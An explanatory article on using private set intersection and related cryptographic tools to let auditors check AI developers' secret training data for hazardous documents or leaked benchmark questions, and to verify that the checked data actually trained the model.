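# Private set intersection as a verification tool in AI governance

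## How two parties can compare secret lists

Private set intersection (PSI) is a cryptographic protocol that lets two parties learn which items their lists share and nothing else about the items. In AI governance, it could help an auditor, perhaps at a government institute, check whether a developer's training set contains hazardous documents, such as detailed methods for making a pathogen more dangerous. The training set is the mass of text from which an AI model learns, and the developer keeps it secret from competitors. If the auditor hands over its list of hazardous documents, the developer's staff will see material that must not spread. If the developer hands over the training set, it loses control of an expensive asset. Neither will hand its list over, so the check does not happen.

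In PSI, a client with a list Y learns X ∩ Y, the items that are also on a server's list X. The server, whose list is usually larger, learns nothing about the client's items. The protocol usually reveals the sizes of both lists, and *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines PSI as computing X ∩ Y without revealing anything beyond those sizes. The paper traces the idea to protocols from 1986 and 1999, before Freedman and colleagues coined the name in 2004. Advertising became a standard use, because a shop and an ad seller can total up the purchases of people who saw an advertisement without exchanging customer lists. Later variants include fuzzy PSI, which also matches items that are close but not identical (*Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF*, 2026), and over-threshold PSI, which reveals only items that at least a set number of parties hold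 (*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection*, 2025).

### Why swapping hashes fails

The obvious shortcut is to compare hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short string, always the same one for the same input, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards. The auditor could hash every document on the list and send the hashes to the developer, who could look for them among the hashes of its own documents.

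Anyone who holds the hashes can test guesses by hashing them and comparing the results, without reversing the hash function. For this reason, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies in a July 2024 post not to treat hashed data as anonymous. They gave the example of Social Security numbers, which are so few that a computer can now try them all in seconds. They also cited a complaint alleging that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing.

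A long document is much harder to guess from scratch than a nine-digit number, but a developer may already hold a copy of much of the public web. If it hashes every page, each match with the auditor's hashes identifies a page that the auditor considers dangerous. Anyone who steals the hashes later can do the same, and the hashes never expire. If the developer sends its hashes to the auditor instead, the auditor could test for any document at all, for years, without the developer noticing. Mixing a secret key into the hash does not help if both parties must know the key to make their hashes comparable. They need a keyed hash that the client cannot compute without the server's help, and that the server can compute for the client without seeing the item.

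PSI serves a wider aim called structured transparency, which is to allow one use of information while blocking others. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) divides it into five parts. Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it, as a postal worker carries a sealed letter. Output privacy stops whoever receives the result from using it to work out the inputs. Input verification gives assurance about the inputs' origin or properties, and output verification gives assurance that the agreed computation ran. Flow governance settles who may change the arrangement. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI, for instance to let outside researchers examine a company's model without receiving a copy of it.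 It argues for such tools in general and does not single out PSI. Within the framework, PSI supplies input privacy but little of the other four parts, and an audit needs at least some of each.

### The Diffie-Hellman protocol

OpenMined, a community that writes open-source privacy software, publishes a library called *PSI*, and its protocol is a good one to learn from because it needs only one mathematical idea. Raising a number h to a power k and then to a power r gives the same result as doing it in the other order: (h^k)^r = (h^r)^k. Each party can therefore add a secret exponent of its own and take it off again later, whatever the other party has done in between. The arithmetic takes place in a group, a set of elements that one can multiply together, chosen so that raising an element to a power is easy and recovering the power afterwards is infeasible. A hash function H maps each item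 to an element of the group. Angelou, Benaissa and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Private Set Intersection with Applications to Contact Tracing*, set out the steps:

1. Setup. The server picks a random secret key k, computes H(x)^k for every item x on its list, packs the results into a compact data structure called a filter, and sends the filter to the client.
2. Request. The client picks its own random secret key r and sends H(y)^r for every item y on its list.
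3. Response. The server raises each value it receives to the power k and returns H(y)^(rk).
4. Comparison. The client raises each reply to the power 1/r, which removes its own key and leaves H(y)^k. It then looks up that value in the filter. If y is also on the server's list, the value is there.

In a toy example, the two parties work modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. They use the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18, which form a group under this multiplication. The server's two items hash to 2 and 3, and its key is 3. It cubes the hashes to get 8 and 27, reduces 27 to 4, and sends 8 and 4. The client's two items hash to 3 and 6, and its key is 2, so it squares the hashes and sends 9 and 13. The server cubes those and returns 16 and 12.

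The client undoes its key by raising each reply to the sixth power. This works because 2 × 6 = 12, one more than 11, and in a group of eleven elements exponents that differ by 11 have the same effect. The reply 16 becomes 4, which is among the values the server sent, so the item that hashes to 3 is on both lists. The reply 12 becomes 9, which the server did not send, so the item that hashes to 6 is only on the client's list.

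The client has only the number 8 for the server's other item. This gives no protection in a group this small, because the client knows that 3 became 4. It can try the few possible keys until it finds the right one, which is also 3, and then work back from 8 to 2. Real groups are much larger. OpenMined's library uses an elliptic curve called P-256, whose group has about 2^256 elements, a number of 78 digits. The secrecy depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which here means that nobody can tell the server's values from random group elements, even after seeing other values raised to the same key. The server sees only the client's hashes raised to a power it does not know.

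A small change produces PSI-cardinality, the variant that reveals only how many items the lists share. In step 3 the server sorts its replies by value instead of returning them in the client's order. The client can still count the matches but can no longer tell which reply belongs to which item. In the toy example it would learn that one of its two items matched.

### False matches, time and data

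A Bloom filter, the kind that Angelou and colleagues benchmarked, saves data but occasionally produces a false match. It records all the items in one table of bits, and the bits for an item that nobody inserted may all have been set by chance when other items were added. The bits for an inserted item are always set, so the filter cannot miss a true match if both parties are honest.

The parties can make false positives as rare as they like by sending more data. For 10,000 items, Angelou and colleagues needed 36 KB for a false-positive rate of one in a million and 72 KB for one in a trillion, or about five extra bits per item for each tenfold reduction. Golomb-compressed sets, now the library's default, took 27 KB and 52 KB. A third option is to send the encrypted values whole, which eliminates false positives but takes more data. The extra data seems worth sending when an accusation against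 a developer depends on a single match, at least in a second run on the items that matched.

In 2020 Angelou and colleagues timed the library on a rented Amazon machine (a T3a.xlarge, with four virtual processors at 2.5 GHz and 16 GiB of memory). They gave the server one million items and set the chance of any false positive in the whole run at one in a billion. Setup took about 184 seconds. The filter was 6.85 MiB for a client with 1,000 items and 7.99 MiB for one with 100,000, because more lookups require a lower error rate for each. For 100,000 client items, the request took about 18 seconds, the server's response 11 and the final comparison 12. For 1,000 client items, those three steps together took less than half a second. A server whose list stays the same can reuse the setup for later queries, which is useful for comparing one large list with many short ones.

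Newer protocols are far faster. Raghuraman and Rindal (2022), in *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE*, reported comparing lists of 2^20 items (about a million) in 0.37 seconds. Ling and colleagues' protocol took 0.74 seconds for lists of the same size on a laptop. The 2022 protocol took 1.03 seconds in their laptop tests, so the timings depend a good deal on the machine. They reported that modern Diffie-Hellman protocols take tens of seconds.

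Most of the gain comes from avoiding a slow exponentiation for every item. In the protocol of Ling and colleagues, the parties begin with at most 128 oblivious transfers, exchanges in which one party holds two random strings and the other receives one of them without revealing which. The client ends up with pairs of strings (a, b), and the server holds one string c from each pair, which is a if its secret bit s is 0 and b if s is 1. The remaining steps use only hashing and simple operations on bits. For each item y and each pair, the client computes D(y) = H(a, y) ⊕ H(b, y), where H now yields a single bit and ⊕ gives 1 when two bits differ. It packs these values into a table that returns D(y) when someone looks up one of the client's items y, and random-looking bits when they look up anything else.

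The server computes H(c, x) ⊕ s·D(x) for each of its own items x. If x is on both lists, the result is always H(a, x), which the client can compute too. When s is 0, the server already has H(a, x). When s is 1, it has H(b, x) ⊕ H(a, x) ⊕ H(b, x), and the two equal terms cancel to leave H(a, x). The bits from all the pairs form a string long enough that items on only one list almost never collide. The server hashes its strings once more and sends them to the client to compare.

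The times below come from the version that Ling and colleagues built to withstand cheating parties.

| Client's items | Server's items | Local network | 100 Mbps | 10 Mbps | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 1.05 million | 0.76 s | 3.8 s | 29 s | 36 MB |
| 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 14.6 s | 63 s | 484 s | 571 MB |
| 65,536 | 16.8 million | 1.5 s | 23 s | 218 s | 257 MB |
| 65,536 | 67.1 million | 5.8 s | 92 s | 837 s | 1,025 MB |

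The last two rows, which compare a short list with a very long one, look most like an audit, and the network is the bottleneck in both. For 65,536 items against 16.8 million on the slowest connection, an older protocol designed for lists of unequal size needed only 90 seconds, excluding one-time setup, because it sends about a quarter as much data. Counting matches without identifying them takes more time and data. With a million items on each side, it took 3.4 seconds on the local network and used 209 MB.

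### What the guarantee covers

Security proofs for PSI differ in strength depending on whether they assume the parties are semi-honest or malicious. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a semi-honest party as one that follows every instruction but tries to learn as much as it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may also deviate from the instructions. The semi-honest assumption may well hold for two hospitals matching patient records, but it may fail for a developer with something to hide.

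In the toy example, a server that deviates from the protocol can hide a match. Suppose it uses the exponent 4 in step 3 instead of its key, 3. The client's 9 then comes back as 6, and the client turns that into 12, which is not among the values the server sent. The client misses the match, and nothing in the four steps alerts it to the deviation.

Protection against malicious parties used to add substantial overhead but now adds almost none. *VOLE-PSI* (Rindal and Schoppmann, 2021) achieved it with "effectively no overhead", and in Ling and colleagues' protocol it added 0.02 seconds to a run with a million items on each side. The security proofs deserve some caution. *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found a flaw in an earlier proof and showed practical attacks that let a cheating client test more items than the proof had allowed for. Ling and colleagues'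 design includes a countermeasure.

Even a sound security proof shows only that a cheating server can achieve nothing beyond what it could achieve by following the protocol with a different list. The server could still use an empty list, which always yields "no match". This is called input substitution. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) raises the same concern about any check of a dataset, since the developer may have trained on a different one.

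The sizes of the lists also leak. The server can count the client's messages, and the client can estimate the length of the server's list from the size of the filter. Either party can pad its list with random dummy items, which takes extra time and bandwidth.

A larger leak arises because the client chooses what to enter. PSI does not require it to own the items on its list, so it can enter guesses and learn which of them the server holds. An auditor allowed 100,000 items could use some of them to find out whether the developer had trained on a particular newspaper's archive. PSI is still much better than swapping hashes, which lets a client test unlimited guesses on its own. With PSI, every guess requires a message to the server, which can cap the number it answers.

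Repeated queries undo much of the protection that PSI-cardinality gives by revealing only the number of matches. A client can run a list twice, once with a given item and once without. If the count is one lower without the item, the item is on the server's list. Jiang, Du and Yan (2023), in *AnonPSI*, worked out how to learn the most from a limited number of queries. Suppose a client has eight targets, three of them on the server's list, and can make two queries. The first query, with all eight, returns 3. If the client then tests four of them, it learns the status of 0.57 targets on average. If it tests only two, it learns the status of 0.93 on average, because a pair is more likely to be entirely on or entirely off the list.

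Servers can defend against this in several ways. Jiang and colleagues mention a cap of 15 queries a day, an Apple protocol that returns a count only above a threshold, and random noise added to the count, though they also designed attacks that work despite noise. They conclude that PSI alone may not give enough privacy. Angelou and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of queries and changing the server's key by running the setup again. Under an unchanged key, the same item produces the same value H(y)^k in every query. If one query on items A and B and another on B and C each return one match, and the matching value is the same both times, the client knows that the match was B. A new key breaks that link, but the server must compute and send the filter again. *PrivacyGo* (2025) discusses a more thorough remedy, circuit-based PSI, which hides even the count and feeds the hidden result into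 a further computation, so that the client might learn only whether there was any match. This can require a lot of extra computation.

Elliptic-curve protocols such as OpenMined's are also risky for records that must stay secret for years, because a large quantum computer could recover the server's key from a single value and the reply to it. A client that had kept the messages from an audit could extract the key once such a computer existed and test unlimited guesses against the old filter. The server's list would then be no better protected than a list of plain hashes. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may still be hazardous in thirty years, so this is a practical objection to using the 2020 protocol for such a list. The faster design of Ling and colleagues is exposed too, but only in the opening oblivious transfers, which their implementation also builds on elliptic curves.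 Replacing these with a quantum-resistant kind would not require changes to the rest of the protocol.

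## Checking training data for listed content

PSI matches only identical items, so an auditor and a developer who want to compare documents must first agree on what counts as an item. A complete check has seven steps:

1. The auditor chooses its list. This could consist of hazardous documents, the questions in a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), copyrighted works or hashes of known illegal images.
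2. The parties agree which data the developer will enter. Models go through several stages of training, each on different data, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, warn that even developers may not have a precise record of it all.
3. Both parties normalise their text by the same rules, for instance by changing everything to lower case and removing punctuation. Otherwise a stray comma could hide a match.
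4. Both cut the text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of consecutive words.
5. Both hash their shingles, discard repeats and run PSI. Image hashes can go straight in.
6. The auditor counts the matches for each listed document and records a finding if the count reaches a threshold that the parties set beforehand.
7. The auditor shares the finding only with the people whom the parties named at the outset.

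### Shingles and thresholds

A 200-word document has 193 eight-word shingles, because the last one starts at word 193. Suppose the developer's copy differs by one word in the middle. The eight shingles that contain this word do not match, but the other 185 do. The hash of the whole document would also differ, so an audit that compared whole-document hashes would miss the copy.

Scattered edits break more shingles. If someone changes one word in ten at random, the probability that all eight words in a shingle stay unchanged is 0.9^8, or 43%, so about 83 of the 193 would still match. Someone who knows the shingle length and wants to hide the document can break every shingle with only 25 edits by changing every eighth word.

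Shorter shingles still match after more edits, but they also match more innocent text. Zhang and colleagues looked for passages from common test sets in the Pile, an open training set from the research group EleutherAI. Some of the overlaps were leaked test questions, but others were quotations from novels and news stories, the full name of a New York court, a camera lens model, and the sentence "If you have any questions, please feel free to give me a call." That sentence contains six eight-word shingles, so an audit that treated a single match as a finding would flag almost any large collection of emails.

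The auditor can remove shingles that also occur in a large sample of harmless text and require a substantial share of a document's shingles to match. A threshold of one half would rule out most stock phrases, but it would also miss the copy with one word in ten changed, which keeps only 43% of its shingles. Before the audit, the parties could test thresholds on copies of public text that they have altered themselves.

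PSI-cardinality is a poor fit here because it gives only the total number of matches. A total of 185 could mean a nearly complete copy of one hazardous document, or a different stock phrase in each of 185 harmless documents. The auditor needs to know which shingles matched, even if it later reports only the number of documents above the threshold.

Even then, the auditor cannot tell where in the training set the matches came from. A hundred matching shingles might come from one copy of a paper or from dozens of pages that each quote a line of it, so someone has to look at the passages in context. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for aid organisations that want to find people registered with more than one of them. A private comparison produces possible duplicates, and a committee with a representative from each organisation then checks the full records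 by hand. In an audit, the auditor could show the matching passages to a few of the developer's staff, who would look up the source documents. This would disclose part of the list, but only text the developer already had.

### Who should be the client

If the auditor is the client, it learns which listed items the developer holds without showing the developer the list. This arrangement suits lists of hazardous documents or secret test questions, as long as the developer caps the number of items the auditor can check, to limit guesses about unrelated data.

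If the developer is the client, it learns which of the listed items it holds, and the auditor learns only what the developer reports back. A dishonest developer could report no matches. Even an honest developer would receive a list of the most dangerous documents in its own collection, which a careless or malicious employee could misuse. Making the developer the client makes more sense when the aim is to clean the data, because a developer that wants to delete illegal images, for example, has to know which files they are.

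### The cost for a large training set

When Angelou and colleagues benchmarked OpenMined's library in 2020, setup for a million server items took about 184 seconds and produced a 6.85 MiB filter. If both figures grow in proportion, setup for ten billion items would take the same machine about 21 days and produce a filter of about 67 GiB. The machine processes each item separately, so a hundred such machines with the same key could finish in about five hours. The developer can also reuse the filter for later audits as long as the key stays the same. An auditor with a thousand 200-word documents would enter 193,000 shingles, which would add only about 80 seconds of computing at the benchmark's speeds.

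Ten billion shingles cover only about ten billion words, because nearly every word starts a new shingle. Training sets for large language models contain trillions of words. For one trillion words, the same calculation gives about 2,100 machine-days and a filter of 6.5 TiB. A company that trains such models could afford the computation, but the filter would be awkward to send and store.

The parties can reduce the number of shingles they compare by keeping, for example, only those whose hash is divisible by ten. Both apply the same rule, so a shingle on both lists is either kept on both or dropped from both. The 200-word document would keep about 19 of its 193 shingles, which is probably enough to recognise it. A 30-word test question would keep only two or three of its 23.

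Reversing the roles takes more time and data transfer. With ten billion items, the developer would spend about 21 days blinding them and the auditor about 13 days raising them to the power of its own key, and about 325 GiB would travel in each direction. The newer protocol of Ling and colleagues, with the auditor as the client, would take about a quarter of an hour on machines with enough memory, based on scaling up its largest local-network test in the same way. However, the developer would have to send about 150 GB again for every new list.

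### Reworded text and fuzzy PSI

None of this helps with rewritten text. Zhang and colleagues note that comparing shingles, more commonly called n-grams, misses translations, summaries and paraphrases. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that rephrased benchmark questions often get past n-gram filters. Images raise a similar problem because cropping a picture or saving it in another format completely changes an ordinary hash of the file.

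Fuzzy PSI treats items as points in space and reports a match when two points lie within a set distance of each other. Checking every pair would be slow, so recent protocols work in two phases, as *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* describes. The parties first give each item an identifier, so that two items within the set distance always receive the same one. Some distant items also receive the same identifier, so the parties then privately check the exact distance for each pair that shares one.

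The protocol in that paper runs 12 to 145 times faster than one from 2024 and 9 to 80 times faster than one from 2025. But it assumes that each item has at least one dimension along which it lies clear of all the others on the same list. Training sets seem unlikely to satisfy this, because they contain many near-copies of the same text. The tests also stopped at 65,536 items a side and 16 dimensions. Running time and data transfer grow quickly as dimensions are added. In *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026), comparing 4,096 items a side took about 0.6 seconds and 3 to 4 MB of data in two dimensions, but 3 to 4 seconds and 101 to 169 MB in eight. Rausch and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 50 dimensions just to represent names, birth dates and similar details.

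They therefore use strings of bits. Their system breaks each record into short runs of letters and converts these into 511 bits, so that similar records agree on most bits. Two records match if they differ in at most 132 bits. To count the differences privately, the party with the stored records picks a random number m for each bit and prepares two messages, m and m + 1. The querying party uses oblivious transfer to receive m if the parties' bits agree and m + 1 if they differ. Each party then adds up its own numbers. The two totals differ by the number of mismatched bits, but neither party knows the other's total. Through a final oblivious transfer, the querying party learns only whether the difference is within the limit.

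On synthetic registration records, this method missed 0.6% of duplicates. It makes no assumption about how far apart the records are, but it has to compare every pair. Checking one record against about a million took 15.6 seconds and required the parties to exchange 649 MiB of data. Checking 4,096 against 4,096 took 267 seconds and 10.1 GiB of data. At that rate, checking a million training documents for 1,000 listed ones would take more than four hours and about 630 GiB. For ten billion training documents, it would take nearly five years. Rausch and colleagues ran their tests on a single processor thread, so more hardware would cut the time, but the parties would still have to exchange more than six petabytes.

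*Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) lists screening for illegal content as one use of fuzzy PSI, but describes the field as at an early stage, with efficiency problems that hinder practical use. A faster alternative is to combine ordinary PSI with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar items a good chance of receiving the same hash. Rausch and colleagues found that this caught 86.5% of duplicates, against 99.4% for their own method, and rejected it for aid registrations. For a training set with billions of documents, missing about one altered copy in seven may be acceptable in exchange for the speed of ordinary PSI, though the rate for long documents could be quite different.

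### Searching for a subject

An auditor often wants to know whether a training set covers a subject, such as how to grow a certain pathogen, rather than whether it contains particular documents. PSI cannot check for a subject because, as *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) points out, neither exact nor fuzzy PSI can match records by meaning. A new set of instructions for growing the pathogen, in words that appear nowhere on the auditor's list, would produce no match.

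The closest real test of such an audit searched for subjects and did not use PSI. In 2024, OpenMined and EleutherAI tested a way for an outside evaluator to search a private training set using OpenMined's software PySyft. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the steps. The evaluator first studied mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents. It then wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted the code to EleutherAI, which hosted the training set and acted as the developer. EleutherAI could ask for changes or approve the code. After approval, the program ran on the real data and produced results for the evaluator.

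The training set had over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but some came from a non-public collection that the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied. This collection contained a good deal of sensitive information about three biological agents: *Bacillus subtilis* (a common soil bacterium), influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The three were fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous pathogens. The program used a standard keyword method, TF-IDF, which ranks a document highly if a search term appears often in it but in few other documents. In the results below, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

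| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the training set returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
| "RSV" | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| "influenza" | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |

OpenMined says the search got a better result for "subtilis" because the term has fewer written variations. Only about one in nine of the documents returned for "RSV" was relevant, and many of the documents the search missed were about products and reagents. The search flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them, then released a summary to the evaluator but not the documents themselves.

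The search was good enough for its aim, a yes-or-no answer on whether the training set contained the agents. A search that found nothing would be weak evidence that they were absent, since the search missed around 40% of the relevant documents for two of the three terms. OpenMined could calculate these figures only because it knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would know this in a real audit, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure how well a search performs before they run it on hidden data.

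PySyft protected the training set but not the query, because EleutherAI had to read the code before approving it. The query's names of three common microbes revealed little, but a program containing the text of hazardous documents would reveal them to the developer, which PSI avoids. However, approved code can carry out almost any analysis, including a search by meaning, which OpenMined considered but did not try. An auditor who needs both could use approved code to search for subjects and PSI to check for items on a secret list. The evaluator also had to trust that the approved code had run on the promised data, and OpenMined left how to prove this to future work.

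### Benchmarks and deduplication

A model that has trained on benchmark questions can score well from memory. OpenAI at first reported no such contamination in a coding test of its model GPT-4. As Zhang and colleagues recount, others later showed that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Benchmark questions are usually public, so developers can search their own training data for them without cryptography. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed that developers publish either the overlap between training and test data or the training data itself whenever they report test scores. Of the 30 models they examined in 2024, nine met this standard, four because their developers released the training data and five because their developers published their methods and results.

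Progress since then has been slow. Zhang and colleagues tried to establish a shared method so that figures from different developers would be comparable. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the method was not widely adopted because developers had little incentive to be transparent. According to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), contamination has become more likely and harder to detect as more benchmark questions enter the data for the later stages of training. Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that detection can reveal contamination but cannot rule it out.

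PSI would be useful for test sets that their owners keep secret. An owner could enter its questions as the client and find out whether any had leaked into the training data, without showing them to the developer. PSI would still miss questions that had leaked in rephrased form.

No published audit appears to have used PSI on an AI model's training data. The closest uses come from research on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Their datasets often overlap, and training on the same text many times wastes computation and makes the model more likely to memorise it. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models* (Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar, 2024) uses PSI to find records that two parties share, so that one can drop its copy. With 50 parties and about 524,000 records each, 30% of them duplicates,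 the faster version of the protocol took 1,160 seconds and the slower one 7,653. In separate training experiments with ten parties, removing duplicates improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by up to 19.62% and cut training time by up to 27.95%.

*Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes duplicates during training, so that parties can join late or drop out. A separate server holds a secret key k and helps each party turn a record m into a tag H(m)^k, using the same blinding step as the Diffie-Hellman protocol. A second server then compares the tags. By default, the system finds only exact copies.

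These experiments suggest that PSI can handle sizeable collections of training text. However, Abadi and colleagues assume that the parties are semi-honest, and Wang and colleagues assume that the data holders are honest. These assumptions are reasonable when every party gains from finding the duplicates, but an auditor cannot rely on them.

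## Making sure the checked data is the data that trained the model

A "no match" result is evidence about the model only if the developer's list came from the data the model trained on. PSI does not check this, so a developer could submit a different list. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this input substitution remains possible even in protocols that withstand malicious parties.

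*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* distinguishes assessment, such as examining what a dataset contains, from verification, such as testing whether a given model was trained on it. PSI is an assessment tool, so an auditor who relies on its result also needs evidence that the developer's list came from a fixed dataset and that the model was trained on that dataset.

### Fixing the dataset in advance

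The developer can start by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes the dataset without revealing it. A common way to make one is with a Merkle tree. Suppose the dataset has four documents. The developer hashes each one to get H1, H2, H3 and H4. It then hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, H3 and H4 together to get H34, and finally H12 and H34 together to get the root, which is the commitment. Changing a single letter in any document changes the root.

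To prove later that document 3 belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals the document along with H4 and H12. The auditor hashes document 3, combines the result with H4 and then with H12, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for one document in ten billion needs 34 hashes, or about 1 KB. These hashes can leak information, because the auditor could test guesses about document 4 against H4. The developer can prevent this by attaching a secret random string to each document before hashing it.

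The developer should publish the root before the auditor's list comes into use, and preferably before training starts. Otherwise, the developer could choose which data to commit to with the audit in mind. Committing to the data takes modest computation, since the developer hashes each document once and avoids the slow exponentiations of Diffie-Hellman PSI.

Authenticated PSI ties the protocol's input to the commitment. Gong and colleagues combined Merkle trees with the fast family of PSI protocols that includes *VOLE-PSI*. Each party proves that its items belong to the set it committed to, and a party that has tampered with its data gets no result. The developer gets no result in an audit anyway, so the auditor would have to treat a failed proof as a failed audit. The proofs also add overhead compared with ordinary PSI. Separate proofs for each of a developer's ten billion shingles would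 total about 10 TiB, compared with about 67 GiB for the filter in the Diffie-Hellman protocol, though proofs that share hashes would reduce this.

An older variant, authorized PSI, constrains the client instead. An authority that both parties trust signs each item the client may enter. For example, a government body could sign the auditor's list of hazardous documents so that the auditor could not also search for a newspaper's archive.

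Membership proofs show that every item the developer entered was in the committed set, but they do not show that the developer entered the whole set, and omissions matter most in an audit. The commitment therefore has to fix the number of items, and the developer has to account for each of them. If the developer committed to documents but the protocol compares shingles, the developer must also prove that it cut the documents up correctly, or else commit to the shingles as well. Even if the protocol's input matches the commitment exactly, the developer may have committed to the wrong dataset.

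### Proving that the data produced the model

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a model is the result of correct training on a committed dataset, which reveals nothing else about the model or the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the general method. The developer writes the computation as a very large set of equations, for example over whole numbers modulo a prime. A matrix multiplication becomes many small multiplications and additions. For functions that are hard to write this way, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. The developer commits to the intermediate values, and the verifier sends random challenges that a developer with false values would almost certainly fail.

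Such a proof can also enforce rules about the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the trainer swaps in a sample the agreed policy does not allow, skips an update, or changes the training settings.

Anyone can check a proof within seconds, but producing one is slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. This is for low-rank fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model. Training a whole network is harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier that is tiny by today's standards.

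A training run for a frontier model has millions of steps. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites an estimate that proving all of them would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and proposes proving only a sample. The developer would commit to the dataset, the starting weights and the training procedure before the run, and to intermediate results during it. Devices on the network between the developer's machines would record hashes of the traffic, as independent evidence that the computation took place. The auditor would then choose steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that the results matched the commitments.

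They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, before the cost of the proofs themselves. Most of the increase comes from making the hardware produce exactly the same numbers every time. Nobody has built the system, and they think a proof of concept is about three years away. They list thirteen open problems. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, and reinforcement learning after the main training run. They describe both techniques as increasingly important for frontier models.

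Another difficulty is that proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the verifier has to know which procedure to check (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the model's architecture in a private specification.

A less computationally demanding approach is to prove a link between model and dataset without proving the training steps. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) report producing such proofs in under a second. They describe a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. That would be useful to a hospital that wants a model trained on its approved records, but less useful to an auditor looking for hazardous documents, because exposure to the approved data does not rule out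 exposure to other data.

### Training witnesses

Another way to save time is to log the whole run and rerun parts of it. An earlier protocol, from 2023, had the developer give the verifier its data, weights and code. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that this protocol could miss small additions of harmful data. It also could not handle training whose data is not fully known in advance, such as reinforcement learning.

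*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) presents a faster method. During training, the software writes a signed log entry for every update to the model. The entry contains hashes of the data used in that update and fingerprints of the model's weights before and after it. The fingerprint at the end of one update must match the fingerprint at the start of the next, so an unrecorded change between them is easy to detect. The software also reruns a random sample of updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change.

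The software makes a fingerprint by projecting each weight matrix onto a small set of fixed directions and hashing the result. This is quick enough to do at every update. Someone could in principle change the weights without changing the fingerprint, but the change would have to affect many weights, which would make a rerun more likely to reveal it.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the 2-billion-parameter model, which they trained on two GPUs, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. By rerunning only 1% of updates, it almost always detected when data had been added, removed or swapped in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

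These overheads are far lower than those of zero-knowledge proofs, but the method requires more trust. The fast version depends on a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. They also assume that the verifier has the finished model and, for the full set of checks, the training data, so a developer that keeps both secret would need an adapted version. The log also lets any verifier check whether any sample was in the training data. This suits the public leaderboard that Liu and Sharma have set up for research models, but it would let a commercial developer's rivals make the unlimited guesses that PSI is meant to prevent.

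### What random checks can catch

Suppose the auditor has a trustworthy record of every item used in training. It picks entries at random, and the developer must prove that each one is in the committed dataset. If a share p of the items is missing from that dataset, the probability that none of n checks finds one is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1% and 3,000 checks, this is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing item. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p checks, so if only one item in a million is missing, the auditor needs about three million.

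In a training set of ten billion documents, 0.1% is ten million documents and one in a million is 10,000. Sampling would quickly expose a developer that had committed to a largely different dataset. It would probably miss ten stray documents, since a 95% chance of finding even one would take about three billion checks. This is a problem for an audit of hazardous material, where a few documents may matter.

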